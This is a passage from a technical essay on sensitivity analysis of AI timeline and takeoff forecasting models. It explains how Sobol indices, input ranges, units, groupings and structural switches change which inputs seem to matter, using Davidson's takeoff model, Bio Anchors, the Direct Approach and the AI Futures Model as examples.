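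Some measures compare whole distributions instead of variances. The delta index is half the average area between the output's probability density before and after learning an input. Pianosi and Wagener's PAWN index uses the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves, which plot the probability of arrival by each date. In the basic toy model, the chance of arrival within 28 months is 32 per cent, but it would be 100 per cent if n were 4, so the gap for n = 4 is 0.68. PAWN then takes the median, mean or maximum of the gaps over all values of n. It can handle runs that never arrive, because the cumulative curve then levels off below 100 per cent.

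However, these measures don't divide the uncertainty into shares, and they depend on more choices by the analyst. Delta needs many runs to estimate a density. PAWN's results depend on how the analyst groups the runs, and Venton and Wright describe a dispute about this. Critics showed that some groupings give biased results, and PAWN's inventors replied that a competent user would avoid those groupings.

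The yes-or-no output is the best of these options for a forecaster with a deadline in mind. Without a deadline, it makes sense to analyze separately which inputs determine whether the milestone arrives at all and which determine the log of the wait when it does. The cut-off influences the results because a single date combines both questions.

### Sobol indices in an AI takeoff model

At least one AI takeoff model comes with published Sobol indices, and it uses a yes-or-no output. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating through better software alone, with a fixed stock of computer chips and human researchers. In his model this requires two conditions. The first is that AI becomes cheap enough to run fast enough:

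efficiency growth / research staff growth > 1

The second condition is that the share of research tasks that only humans can do shrinks fast enough. That depends on the growth of the task horizon, how much of this growth comes from software, how research work is spread over short and long tasks, and how easily one kind of task can substitute for another. It also depends on the growth of research staff, which appears in both conditions.

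At Tadepalli's central values, the first ratio is 1.07, just above the threshold, and the equivalent ratio for the second condition is 3.45. He drew the six inputs independently 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The first-order indices for whether both hold are:

| Input | First-order index |
|---|---|
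| Efficiency growth | 0.45 |
| Research staff growth | 0.11 |
| Spread of task lengths | 0.02 |
| Substitution between tasks | 0.02 |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 0.01 |
| Task horizon growth | 0.00 |

Learning all the inputs except efficiency growth would remove 24 per cent of the variance, so the total-order index of efficiency growth is 0.76, well above its first-order index of 0.45. The six first-order indices sum to 0.61, so interactions account for the other 39 per cent of the variance, and most of that involves efficiency growth. Some of the interaction arises because the output is yes-or-no, as in the toy model. The rest comes from the model's structure, in which an explosion needs both conditions at once and the first depends on a ratio close to its threshold.

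Efficiency growth's top rank looks reliable, since an explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Its Sobol index of 0.45 may, if anything, be too low. Tadepalli combined four published estimates, which run from 0.09 to 1.17 a year on a logarithmic scale, but set the width of the combined distribution by averaging their error margins, without accounting for the disagreement between them. The resulting 95% range of 0.42 to 2.02 excludes the lowest estimate.

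The bottom of the ranking is less certain. Task horizon growth has a first-order index of 0.00, but an input can score close to zero on that measure and still matter through interactions, as technology C did in the biofuel model. Tadepalli doesn't report total-order indices for individual inputs, and his published figures imply only that the one for horizon growth can't exceed about 0.39. The true value is probably much lower, since he gives horizon growth a narrow range and the second condition already holds in 85 per cent of draws. Even a low value wouldn't mean that the task horizon hardly matters for AI forecasts, because this model is used only to assess whether an explosion is possible and doesn't predict when any milestone will arrive.

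Tadepalli concludes that better measurements of efficiency growth have the highest "value of information". He means that they would remove the most variance, which is different from how much they would benefit a decision-maker. One web search and one preprint search found no other AI timeline or takeoff model with published Sobol indices, but they could easily have missed some. The AI Futures Model would be a harder test of the method because it has 33 parameters and outputs dates, but the analysis would take 35,840 runs, only about three and a half times as many as Davidson's simulation already used.

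## How input ranges and units set the ranking

A sensitivity ranking describes a model together with the uncertainty that its author has stated. If a forecaster gives an input a narrow range, that input looks unimportant however strongly the model responds to it. For an input whose effect is close to a straight line, the contribution to the variance is roughly

contribution ≈ (change in output per unit of input)² × variance of the input

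The first factor comes from the model, and the second comes from the forecaster and need not reflect anyone's belief about the world. According to mogp-emulator's *Discussion*, a page from a statistics software manual, what the chosen distribution means depends on whether the analyst wants to simplify the model or explain the uncertainty in its output. For example, an analyst checking whether an input can stay fixed might try a deliberately wide range, and the resulting index would be a poor guide to what to research.

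### A narrower range

In the basic toy model, d runs from 3 to 7 months per doubling and has a first-order index of 0.45, compared with 0.52 for n. Suppose a second forecaster is more confident about the pace of progress and narrows d to 4–6 months. Halving the range divides the variance of d by four, from 1.33 to 0.33, so d's contribution to the output variance falls from 65.3 to 16.3. The index of d drops to 0.18, and the index of n rises to 0.81.

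The input n is unchanged and still contributes 75 to the variance. Its share rose only because the total fell from 144.3 to 92.3. The model is unchanged too, so with seven doublings to go, one more month per doubling still adds seven months to the wait.

The low index for d is correct if the second forecaster has good evidence for the narrower range, because there is less left to learn about d. If the forecaster is merely overconfident, researchers who follow the ranking will neglect the input they most need to study.

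### Hours, doublings and rates

The ranking can also depend on how the forecaster spreads probability between the end points of a range. So far, every number of doublings from 4 to 10 has been equally likely, which puts the required horizon between 192 and 12,288 hours. Another forecaster might keep the same end points but treat every number of hours between them as equally likely.

Half of the probability then lies above 6,144 hours, in the last of the six doublings between the end points, compared with a sixth under the original assumption. The average number of doublings needed rises from 7 to about 8.7, while the variance of n halves from 3 to 1.5. The smaller variance reduces the contribution of n, and the higher average increases that of d, which now multiplies more doublings. The index of n falls to about 0.27 and that of d rises to about 0.72.

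The same thing can happen to d. Some researchers report progress as months per doubling and others as doublings per year. A range of 3 to 7 months is the same as 1.7 to 4 doublings per year, but a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the yearly rate puts more weight on fast progress. That is enough to erase the lead of n:

| Assumption | Index for n | Index for d | Mean wait in months |
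|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranges | 0.52 | 0.45 | 35.0 |
| d narrowed to 4–6 months | 0.81 | 0.18 | 35.0 |
| Required horizon spread evenly over hours | 0.27 | 0.72 | 43.3 |
| Pace spread evenly over doublings per year | 0.48 | 0.49 | 31.1 |

Changing an input's units doesn't change the sensitivity indices if the forecaster converts the distribution as well, so that each value keeps its probability. The indices can change when the forecaster treats "equally likely" as a neutral choice in any unit, because a distribution that is flat in one unit is usually lopsided in another.

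It makes more sense to measure the required horizon in doublings than in hours. Spreading probability evenly over hours across Lifland's range of one month to 1,200 years would put nine-tenths of it above 120 years. Davidson also used a logarithmic scale, sampling evenly between his low, central and high values. There is no equally clear reason to measure the pace of progress in months per doubling rather than doublings per year.

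In *Sensitivity analysis of a sensitivity analysis*, Paleari and Confalonieri (2016) measured how much the choice of input distributions affects the ranking of inputs in a model of rice growth. They generated many plausible sets of distributions, like those different modellers would derive from different selections of the literature, and computed Sobol indices for each set. The top two inputs swapped places in 22 per cent of cases, even though this model's behaviour changes little from one setting to another. Inputs with nonlinear effects or interactions caused most of the instability. Both are common in AI takeoff models, so rankings of their inputs may also be unstable.

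### Splitting and merging inputs

A modeller also decides what counts as one input. Suppose the forecaster splits n into two stages, such as the doublings needed to reach some intermediate horizon and the doublings needed after that. Each stage independently takes 2 to 5 doublings, so the total still runs from 4 to 10. Each stage now has an index of only 0.18, and the index for d rises to 0.62.

Part of the change occurs only because two inputs now split the contribution that one made before. The rest comes from a real drop in the stated uncertainty. The variance of the total falls from 3 to 1.5 because a long first stage is often offset by a short second one. A forecaster who splits an input and draws the parts independently can therefore become more confident without meaning to.

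Grouping the two stages gives them a single first-order index of 0.36. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) defines this index in the same way for a group as for a single input, so it includes any interactions inside the group. If the two stages always rose and fell together, their total would again be spread evenly from 4 to 10, and the group's index would return to the original 0.52. Grouping alone can't recover the lost variance, so the forecaster also has to restore the correlation between the stages.

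Grouping inputs can also change which one ranks first. With g included in the toy model, n (the number of doublings) had the highest individual index at 0.33, followed by g at 0.31 and d at 0.24. But d and g both describe the pace of progress, and as a group their index is 0.57. The better grouping depends on what a research project could find out. A study of past trends would probably inform both d and g, so their joint index is the relevant one for deciding whether to fund it.

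Grouping inputs also saves computing time, because the analyst can swap all of a group's columns at once. With 1,024 rows per table, sorting the 33 inputs of the AI Futures Model into six groups would cut the analysis from 35,840 runs to 8,192.

Inputs within a group may be correlated, but the groups must be independent of each other, as *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty* (2025) specifies. The variance then splits among the groups and their interactions. *Sensitivity indices for independent groups of variables* (2018) combines this split with Shapley effects, which can divide a group's share of the variance among its correlated inputs.

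The Full Takeoff Model fits the independence condition poorly. Davidson treats the compute needed to train human-level AI as one input, drawn from a Bio Anchors distribution that pools several anchors, but splits investment into several growth rates, including those for global spending on chips, the share of chips used in the largest training run, and research spending on hardware and on software. Ranking inputs one at a time favours the pooled one, which may partly explain why the training requirement came first.

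Davidson correlated the training requirement with investment growth and with the effective compute gap between 20 per cent and full automation, so the requirement and the investment inputs can't be compared as separate groups. The smallest valid group containing the requirement also includes the gap and the investment inputs, and that group's index couldn't show which of the three matters most. Shapley effects could at least divide the output variance among them.

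### Two distributions for one input

Davidson ran the Full Takeoff Model with two distributions for the training requirement, because some people found the Bio Anchors figures too high. The standard one has a median of about 10³⁶ FLOP and the "aggressive" one about 10³¹. Epoch AI, which ran the simulations, describes the two analyses as otherwise the same. The dates below are for the first year in which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks:

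| Result | Standard | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2029.6 | 2027.0 |
| Median | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| 80th percentile | 2070.3 | 2044.1 |
| 90th percentile | 2100 or later | 2054.9 |
| Median takeoff, in years | 2.9 | 1.7 |

*Monte Carlo analysis*, the results page on the model's website, gives the same median of 2043.3 for the standard run. It states the requirement in terms of 2022 algorithms, while Davidson's report uses 2020 algorithms. At his assumed rate of software progress, those two years change the requirement by less than a factor of two, which is negligible compared with the 100,000-fold difference between the two runs.

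Changing one input's distribution moved the median 9.6 years earlier and narrowed the gap between the 10th and 80th percentiles from about 41 years to 17. It probably also changed how much the other inputs matter, because when the requirement is low, they have less time to affect the date.

*Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* examines the model's parallelisation penalty, an input that sets how much faster research goes when more people work on it. Changing it from 0.7 to 0.1, which makes extra researchers much less useful, delays full automation by five years at the best-guess settings. A commenter objected that the same change adds three years at his preferred settings and two at the aggressive ones. The reviewer agreed and added that the delay would exceed five years at the conservative settings.

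This comparison also depends on the unit of the output. With the penalty at 0.7, full automation arrives in 2040 at the best-guess settings and in 2027 at the aggressive ones. Counting from 2023, five extra years lengthen the wait at the best-guess settings by about 30 per cent, and two extra years lengthen the wait at the aggressive settings by half. The penalty therefore matters more at the best-guess settings when the output is measured in years, but not when it is measured as a percentage change in the wait.

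### Impossible combinations

A simulation may not use the range given in the model's input sheet. Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs about four orders of magnitude more effective compute than 20 per cent automation, and he considered one to eight plausible. But the training requirement for full automation limits this gap. He judged that 10²⁷ FLOP wouldn't be enough to automate 20 per cent of tasks, so the gap can be at most nine orders of magnitude if full automation requires 10³⁶ FLOP, and at most four if it requires 10³¹.

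Most of the combinations Davidson redrew had a low requirement and a large gap. Redrawing them cut the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude, which by itself shortened the median takeoff from about five years to about four.

When he redrew a combination, he kept the training requirement and replaced the other inputs, because Bio Anchors had already adjusted its distribution for the fact that transformative AI didn't seem close. Redrawing the requirement would have counted the same evidence twice. If he had redrawn every input, the surviving runs would have had higher requirements, because low ones fail the test more often. The choice of which inputs to redraw therefore affects the input ranges, and through them the ranking. A ranking from such a simulation should be reported with the input distributions of the surviving runs, as well as those the modeller entered.

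### Checks on a ranking

The easiest check is to use the same percentiles for every input. If an analyst moves n across its full range but d only between its 10th and 90th percentiles, n ranks first in the toy model, with a swing of 30 months against 22.4 for d. If the ranges are swapped, d ranks first, with 28 months against 24 for n. *Deterministic Sensitivity Analysis Under Ignorance* (Gandjour, 2021) discusses a proposal from health economics to move each input through several steps set by percentiles of its distribution. Labels such as "conservative" and "aggressive" give less assurance that inputs are treated equally. The same value can also be aggressive for one output and conservative for another. In Davidson's model, a small gap is aggressive for takeoff speed but delays full automation. Equal percentiles still don't help if the forecaster was overconfident about one input and not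 another.

Reporting the response per unit beside the share of variance also lets readers apply their own ranges. In Davidson's two runs, the median date moved by about 1.9 years for each order of magnitude in the median training requirement. A reader who is sure of the requirement to within a factor of ten can see that it matters little to their forecast, even if it dominates Davidson's.

The response has to be measured in a sensible unit. In the toy model, raising the required horizon from 192 to 292 hours adds three months to the wait, but another 100 hours at the top of the range adds only about two days. Each doubling of the horizon adds the same amount throughout the range, so doublings are a more sensible unit here than hours. The response should also be averaged over the other inputs. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer asked Davidson for this average and for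 the interaction between each pair of inputs.

Testing other distributions doesn't always require new runs. An analyst who has saved runs with d between 3 and 7 can test a range of 4–6 by discarding the runs outside it and recomputing the first-order indices. To spread the required horizon evenly over hours, the analyst can weight each run in proportion to 2ⁿ, so that a run with n = 10 counts 64 times as much as one with n = 4. Because the weights are uneven, 10,000 runs then give estimates about as precise as 4,700 equally weighted runs would.

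Hart and Gremaud automate the search for a damaging change. Their method divides the space of inputs into boxes, calculates whether more probability in each box would raise or lower an index, and shifts probability in the direction that moves the index most. The analyst chooses how large the shift may be. The method assumes that every combination within the ranges is possible, so it doesn't directly apply to a simulation like Davidson's, which rejects some combinations. Reweighting also can't add values that the original runs never included, so *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) recommends starting with wide ranges and putting more probability near the best estimate.

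Ranges from someone who actually disagrees are more informative than hypothetical changes of this kind. The same reviewer of Davidson's report argued that several of its arguments about the compute gap give only lower bounds, so Davidson should have taken roughly the largest instead of averaging them. That would make the gap larger than Davidson's best guess, whereas ruling out impossible combinations made it smaller. A rerun with the reviewer's range would also need higher training requirements, because otherwise the simulation would reject many of the large gaps.

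The instructions for the *Full Takeoff Model* code explain how anyone can copy the input sheet, change the values and run the model again. One user's update, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year and lowered the training requirement from 10³⁶ to about 10³² FLOP. With these inputs, the model's forecast date for full automation moved from 2040 to around 2030.

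Since both inputs changed together, there is no single way to divide the ten years between them. If we ignore the feedback from automation, cutting the training requirement by four orders of magnitude moves the date about ten years earlier when effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, but less than four years earlier when it grows 12-fold. With the update's growth figures, disagreement about the training requirement affects the date much less than it did in the original model.

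## Switching model parts on and off

A scenario toggle changes a model's equations rather than its inputs. The modeller removes a mechanism or replaces an assumption, runs the model again and compares the results. In Davidson's model, for example, AI speeds up research once it can do part of the work. Running the model without that mechanism shows how much the forecast depends on it.

### What a switch can show

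Some switches amount to setting an input to a special value, usually zero. In the AI Futures Model, software improves according to

growth rate of S = research effort / S^β

Here S is the efficiency of AI software, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If β is zero, doubling the research effort permanently doubles the growth rate of S. If β is 1, doubling the effort speeds up growth only temporarily, so software ends up twice as efficient as it would have been but grows no faster than before. A modeller who varies β between 0.5 and 2 won't see what the forecast would be without diminishing returns, because that requires setting β to zero.

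The AI 2027 timelines model had no β. Its equations implied that if AI doubled the pace of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast for as long as the speedup lasted. Its developers later admitted they hadn't realised they were assuming this. Varying each input across its range couldn't have revealed the mistake, because no input controlled it.

A forecaster can also include a switch in a Monte Carlo simulation by giving each version of the model a probability and drawing one at random in each run. The spread of dates then reflects uncertainty about the equations, and the forecaster can compute a Sobol index for the switch as for any other input.

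*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the August 2026 version of the AI Futures Model, which does something close to switching parts on and off. The model now has three ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. They extrapolate the task horizon, coding uplift (how many times faster programmers work with AI help), and the revenue of the leading AI company, respectively. Each developer gives each method a weight, and the model combines the three forecasts using those weights.

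All three methods gave nearly the same date with inputs from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the developers, and this agreement made him somewhat more confident in the date. But he chose those inputs by judgement, and the developers concede that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. The three methods also share the rest of the model, so an error there would affect all of them. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three separate models would be.

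Switching one part of a model can also change what the other inputs mean. For instance, Kokotajlo doubts that he should keep the same required horizon for an automated coder when he switches from faster-than-exponential to exponential horizon growth.

### Davidson's five takeoff times

Davidson starts from a toy model in which takeoff time is a distance divided by a speed. The distance is his best-guess gap of four orders of magnitude in effective compute between 20 per cent and full automation. Companies cross the first of these quickly by devoting a larger share of the world's AI chips to one training run. After that, progress slows to about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. The average speed is about 0.5, so takeoff lasts eight years. He then moves to fuller versions:

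| Version | Takeoff in years |
|---|---|
| Toy model, human investment only | 8 |
| Full model of human investment, with more bottlenecks | 12 |
| AI automation added | 5 |
| Monte Carlo median, after redrawing impossible combinations | 4 |
| AI research may be easier to automate than other work | 3 |

Only the changes to 12 and to 5 years come from different mechanisms. The estimate falls to 4 because the redrawing leaves a smaller compute gap, and to 3 because another input is allowed to vary. The last two figures are also medians of many runs, whereas the earlier ones each come from a single set of best guesses.

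AI automation has the largest effect, cutting takeoff time by a factor of about 2.5. If AI performs a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which raises output by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). Output rises further if there are far more AI systems than people, but the tasks that only people can do still limit it. Under Davidson's best guess for the strength of this limit, the factor is at most 1/(1 − x)³. Automating 20 per cent of tasks therefore multiplies output by between 1.25 and about 2, and automating half multiplies it by between 2 and 8. The same formula applies to research, so progress accelerates as AI crosses the gap.

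Another of Davidson's mechanisms lets developers make up for a smaller training run by having the finished AI do more computation on each task. He cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger. Including this trade-off makes his best-guess date for full automation about five years earlier.

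### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project used a similar breakdown to explain why its December 2025 model gave later dates than the April 2025 one. With every input at Lifland's median, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. The developers divide the five years as follows:

| Change | Approximate delay in years |
|---|---|
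| Updated parameter values | 1 |
| Weaker effects from early AI automation | 2 |
| Slower growth of compute and staff | 1 |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 |

The second and fourth rows change how the model works, so structure accounts for about three of the five years. The two years in the second row come partly from adding diminishing returns and partly from reducing the speedup from AI systems that can't yet replace human coders. About half of that reduction came from fixing a bug in how the old model filled in values between present systems and a superhuman coder. The other half came from switching to a less optimistic way of filling them in.

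The January 2027 date comes from the version of the old model with faster-than-exponential horizon growth. The delay is shorter, a little over three years, when measured from the exponential version's date of September 2028.

The apparent change in a forecast also depends on which statistics are compared. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) distinguishes the most likely year for a milestone, the median date and the date a model gives when every input is set to its median. It criticizes several newspapers for comparing the most likely year from April 2025 with the new model's median-input date. The developers' own forecasts, which also draw on evidence from outside the model, changed by less than five years between April 2025 and January 2026. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks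 moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035.

### Adding time to a risk model

Froolow, who has taught modelling in health economics, tested a structural change in Joe Carlsmith's 2021 model of AI risk. The original model treats catastrophe as a chain of six events and multiplies their probabilities. It gives a 9.8 per cent risk of a catastrophe caused by AI outside human control when the probabilities come from a survey of people concerned about AI risk.

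Multiplying the probabilities leaves out when each event happens. Froolow changed the model so that each simulation draws a time for every stage and ends with whichever outcome comes first: an AI catastrophe, an unrelated catastrophe such as a pandemic, or a complete solution to the alignment problem (making AI do what people intend). This lowers the estimated risk by almost a third, to 6.7 per cent. Froolow kept the probability of each event at the survey average so that better estimates of those probabilities couldn't explain the difference.

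The survey's median date for solving alignment was 2060, while its median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the question was asked. If every simulation used the medians, the solution would always arrive three to six years too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected the solution to come before a catastrophe, and drawing dates from individual answers gives their views some weight.

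Some of the probability moved to pandemics and other disasters that came first, so not all of the reduction is good news. Froolow's change also combines two switches, one that lets alignment research succeed first and one that lets other catastrophes happen first, and the comparison between 9.8 and 6.7 per cent doesn't separate their effects. Froolow doesn't claim that the new model is better for every purpose, because it treats solving alignment as a single event that removes all risk, an assumption that Carlsmith's simpler model avoids.

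### Why the order of the steps matters

A breakdown that changes a model one step at a time can give different answers depending on the order. Suppose the basic toy model, with seven doublings of five months each, has two switches. One makes each doubling take 10 per cent less time than the last. The other halves the pace of progress from month 24 onwards, perhaps because investment dries up. Rounded to whole months, the wait is 35 months with both switches off, 26 with only the acceleration, 46 with only the slowdown and 28 with both. The credit for the seven-month reduction then depends on which switch comes first:

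| Order | Effect of acceleration | Effect of slowdown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration first | −9 | +2 | −7 |
| Slowdown first | −18 | +11 | −7 |
| Average of the two | −13.5 | +6.5 | −7 |

Without the acceleration, 11 months of progress remain at month 24, and the slowdown doubles the time they take. With the acceleration, only two months remain, so the slowdown adds much less time. The effect attributed to each part therefore depends on which is switched on first, and neither order is more correct.

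Averaging each change's effect over all orders removes the arbitrary choice of order, and the averages still add up to the total change. Shapley effects use the same calculation, but applied to a variance instead of a change in the result. It requires one run for every combination of switches, which is 2^m runs for m switches. The four changes in the AI Futures Project's breakdown have 24 orders but only 16 combinations, and the model takes about a second to run.

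Those four changes probably interact. When experiments need a lot of compute, extra AI labour speeds up research less, so weaker automation should add less delay if the model already includes the compute requirement. But the developers might not be able to run all 16 combinations, because some of the updated parameters may not fit into the old equations. They would then have to average over the orders in which the changes can be made, or treat inseparable changes as one.

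Davidson's sequence has the same problem. It attributes a seven-year reduction in takeoff time to automation because it adds automation after the extra bottlenecks, which had lengthened takeoff to 12 years. If automation were added first and reduced the toy model's eight years by the same factor, it would save less than five years, and the bottlenecks would then add less than two years instead of four. Reporting each step as a ratio would remove the dependence on order here, but only because the calculation assumes that the factor stays the same.

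An average can also hide an interaction that readers would want to know about. In the toy example, the slowdown's average effect of 6.5 months is far from its effect in either order. With only two switches, it is better to publish all four results so readers can see when the slowdown matters.

### Equations or numbers first

Froolow argues that AI risk researchers have put too much effort into refining parameters and too little into questioning the structure of their models. A search of three online forums found many methods for estimating inputs, including expert surveys and prediction markets, but only one published structural model, Carlsmith's. Froolow, who is not an AI expert, built the time-dependent version from an objection others had already raised. It still changed the estimate by almost a third, so experts could probably find larger effects.

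The AI Futures Project's experience supports this. More than half of the five-year delay came from structural changes, and the developers say that improvements to their modelling changed their views more than new evidence did. The model's structure is still changing. Until August 2026, it left out the time companies need to retrain their AI systems before they benefit from better algorithms. Including that time made the modelled takeoff somewhat slower.

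Switches can test only the mechanisms that someone has thought to include. Forecasters sometimes adjust by hand for what a model leaves out. In January 2026, Lifland set his median for the automated coder about a year and a half later than his model's, partly to allow for unknown mistakes. For AI that matches top experts, he set his date about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out AI's ability to speed up chip research and the wider economy.

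In December 2025, Kokotajlo made a narrower argument than Froolow's. He wrote that, at that stage, disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about parameter values. He expected little new evidence on takeoff in the following year, but still wanted better estimates of the main inputs. He also listed several measurements, including coding uplift and AI revenue, that could change his forecast of when the automated coder would arrive.

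The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months of the model's release, and that Lifland's moved by a similar amount. One reason was the switch to METR's updated horizon measurements.

Much of the disagreement between people who use the same equations also comes from their choice of parameter values. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the difference between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's takeoff forecasts to their different estimates of how quickly AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Kokotajlo's median for this input is 3. Lifland's was 2.1 until he raised it to 2.3 because of results from a forthcoming evaluation.

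Better equations can also create a need for better numbers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a simple model in which coding uplift minus one grows exponentially until it reaches the level of an automated coder:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which together give a wait of about 21 months. He treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study's results, as roughly a lower bound on present uplift. Using that value lengthens the wait to 44 months, while using 4, the average from a survey of Anthropic's staff, shortens it to 13. These two values put the milestone more than two and a half years apart, so a forecaster who accepts the uplift method still needs a better measurement of present uplift.

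## What dominates compute-based timeline and takeoff models

In a compute-based model, AI reaches a milestone when the largest training run uses a required amount of effective compute. The date depends on how far that requirement is above current levels and how fast effective compute grows. Forecasters have disagreed about the requirement by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so the requirement tends to dominate the results.

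### Bio Anchors

Because Bio Anchors fixed the rates at which chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, most of the spread in its dates had to come from the training requirement. Davidson lists the model's dates at three requirements beside those of his own Full Takeoff Model:

| Training requirement, in FLOP | Bio Anchors | Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 2050 | 2044 |
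| 10³⁹ | 2062 | 2050 |

The Bio Anchors dates are for transformative AI, and Davidson's are for a harder milestone, AI that could readily automate nearly all cognitive work. Davidson gives the difference in the last row as 8 years, not 12, so one of that row's figures must be wrong. Whichever figure is wrong, the second thousandfold increase delays the Bio Anchors date more than the first does. One reason is that spending on the largest training run in Bio Anchors grows by only 3 per cent a year once it reaches about $200 billion.

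The fixed inputs mattered too. Bio Anchors assumed that the efficiency of training algorithms doubles every 2.5 years, although most measurements in particular fields gave one to two years. Davidson kept the slower rate to be cautious and estimated that a faster one would bring his dates forward by two to five years. Cutting the training requirement by one or two orders of magnitude would have about the same effect.

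### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, replaced the biological analogies with a test based on language. It assumes that AI will be transformative once a human judge can't tell its scientific writing from a scientist's over a long enough text, such as one paper. The approach relies on a scaling law, which is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that relates a language model's prediction error to its training compute.

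The scaling law gives the amount of text a perfect judge would need to identify the AI. People need more, so Epoch AI multiplies this amount by a "slowdown factor". If a perfect judge needs 25 pages and the factor is 10, a human needs 250 pages. No one had measured the factor, and Epoch AI gave it a range of 6.6 to 433 (10th to 90th percentile).

The model's median date was 2033. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* describes what happened when its researchers entered other values in the interactive version:

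| Change | Median date |
|---|---|
| None | 2033 |
| Slowdown factor of 5 to 100 | 2039 |
| Slowdown factor of 2 to 5 | 2076 |
| AI must be convincing over ten times as much text | 2057 |

The dates move so far because of the exponents in the scaling law. The amount of text a perfect judge needs is inversely proportional to the reducible error, the part of the prediction error that more training can remove. With DeepMind's original exponents, and with compute split optimally between a larger model and more data, the reducible error is proportional to compute^(−0.154). An AI therefore needs 10^(1/0.154), or about three million, times as much compute to be convincing over ten times as much text.

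Dividing the slowdown factor by ten has exactly the same effect, because the calculation uses only the ratio of the text length to the factor. The two uncertain inputs can therefore be treated as one. The three changes in the table raise the required compute by about 2.5, 8 and 6.5 orders of magnitude, measured from the logarithmic midpoints of the ranges, and delay the median by 6, 43 and 24 years respectively. The larger changes add more years of delay per order of magnitude, partly because the model caps how far algorithms can improve and how much of the world's output companies can spend on training.

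Changes that favored earlier dates had little effect, and the earliest median Convergence Analysis could get was 2025. By default, the model excludes any requirement that past training runs had already met, so optimistic inputs can't move the date much. A tornado diagram for this model would have much longer bars toward later dates.

The scaling law is also uncertain. In 2024, Epoch AI reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published chart and found that DeepMind's formula fitted it poorly. When Convergence Analysis put Epoch AI's new exponents into a separate version of the model's code, the median date moved from 2054 to 2044 and the median compute requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP. That code uses different assumptions from the interactive version, so the ten-year shift is more informative than either date.

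### The Full Takeoff Model's ranking for takeoff speed

Davidson's parameter-importance analysis moved each input from its conservative to its aggressive value and held the others fixed. He ranked the inputs that matter most for takeoff speed as follows:

1. The effective compute needed to train AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he defines as AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks.
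2. The gap in effective compute between AGI and AI that can perform 20 per cent of those tasks.
3. The parallelisation penalty on research.
4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier it is to automate AI research than other work.
6. How much the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back research.
7. How far extra thinking time can make up for a smaller training run.

The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* thought the compute gap, second on Davidson's list, was probably the most important input. The two views are partly compatible, because a low training requirement rules out a large gap. An analysis that holds the gap fixed omits this effect, so Davidson's method may understate how much the requirement matters.

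Companies also cross the gap faster if AGI is easier to develop. The quickest way for them to enlarge a training run is to devote a bigger share of the world's AI chips to it. Davidson estimated in 2023 that this share could still grow by three to four orders of magnitude, but that only one or two would remain by 2030. He expected the share to triple every year once investors recognised AI's potential, until it reached a cap. If AGI is easy, the share is still small when takeoff begins, so companies can cross much of the gap by raising it. If AGI is hard, the share is already near its cap by then, and companies must wait for better chips, better algorithms and larger budgets.

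Davidson's simple calculation without AI automation shows how the two effects combine. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, takeoff lasts eight years. Halving the gap to two orders of magnitude cuts that by roughly two-thirds, to two to three years, because companies cross one order of magnitude by using a larger share of chips, which leaves only one to cross at the slow rate.

In the Monte Carlo analysis, lowering the median training requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP cut the median takeoff time from 2.9 to 1.7 years, the 10th percentile from 0.8 to 0.5 years, and the 90th from 12.5 to 6.1 years. Davidson's personal forecast, which also allows for factors the model leaves out, was a 50 per cent chance of a takeoff shorter than three years. In a post also titled *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he wrote that he would raise this to about 70 per cent if his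 median requirement were 10³¹ FLOP.

The result also depends on which tasks define takeoff. Davidson measured a second version, the time from 20 to 100 per cent automation of hardware and software research instead of the whole economy. Lowering the training requirement cut the median for this version by 14 per cent, from 4.3 to 3.7 years, compared with 41 per cent for the economy. The fifth input in his list also loses its main effect on this measure. When AI research is easier to automate than other work, AI has already automated much of it by the time it can do 20 per cent of the economy's tasks, which shortens takeoff. The second version starts when AI can do 20 per cent of research tasks, so research automation is not already far along at the start.

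### Returns to research effort

Three of the inputs in the ranking describe how research effort turns into progress. The returns to research state how many times a technology's efficiency doubles when cumulative research spending doubles. Davidson's fit to historical data gave about 5 for hardware and 1.25 for software:

growth of software efficiency = 1.25 × growth of cumulative software research spending

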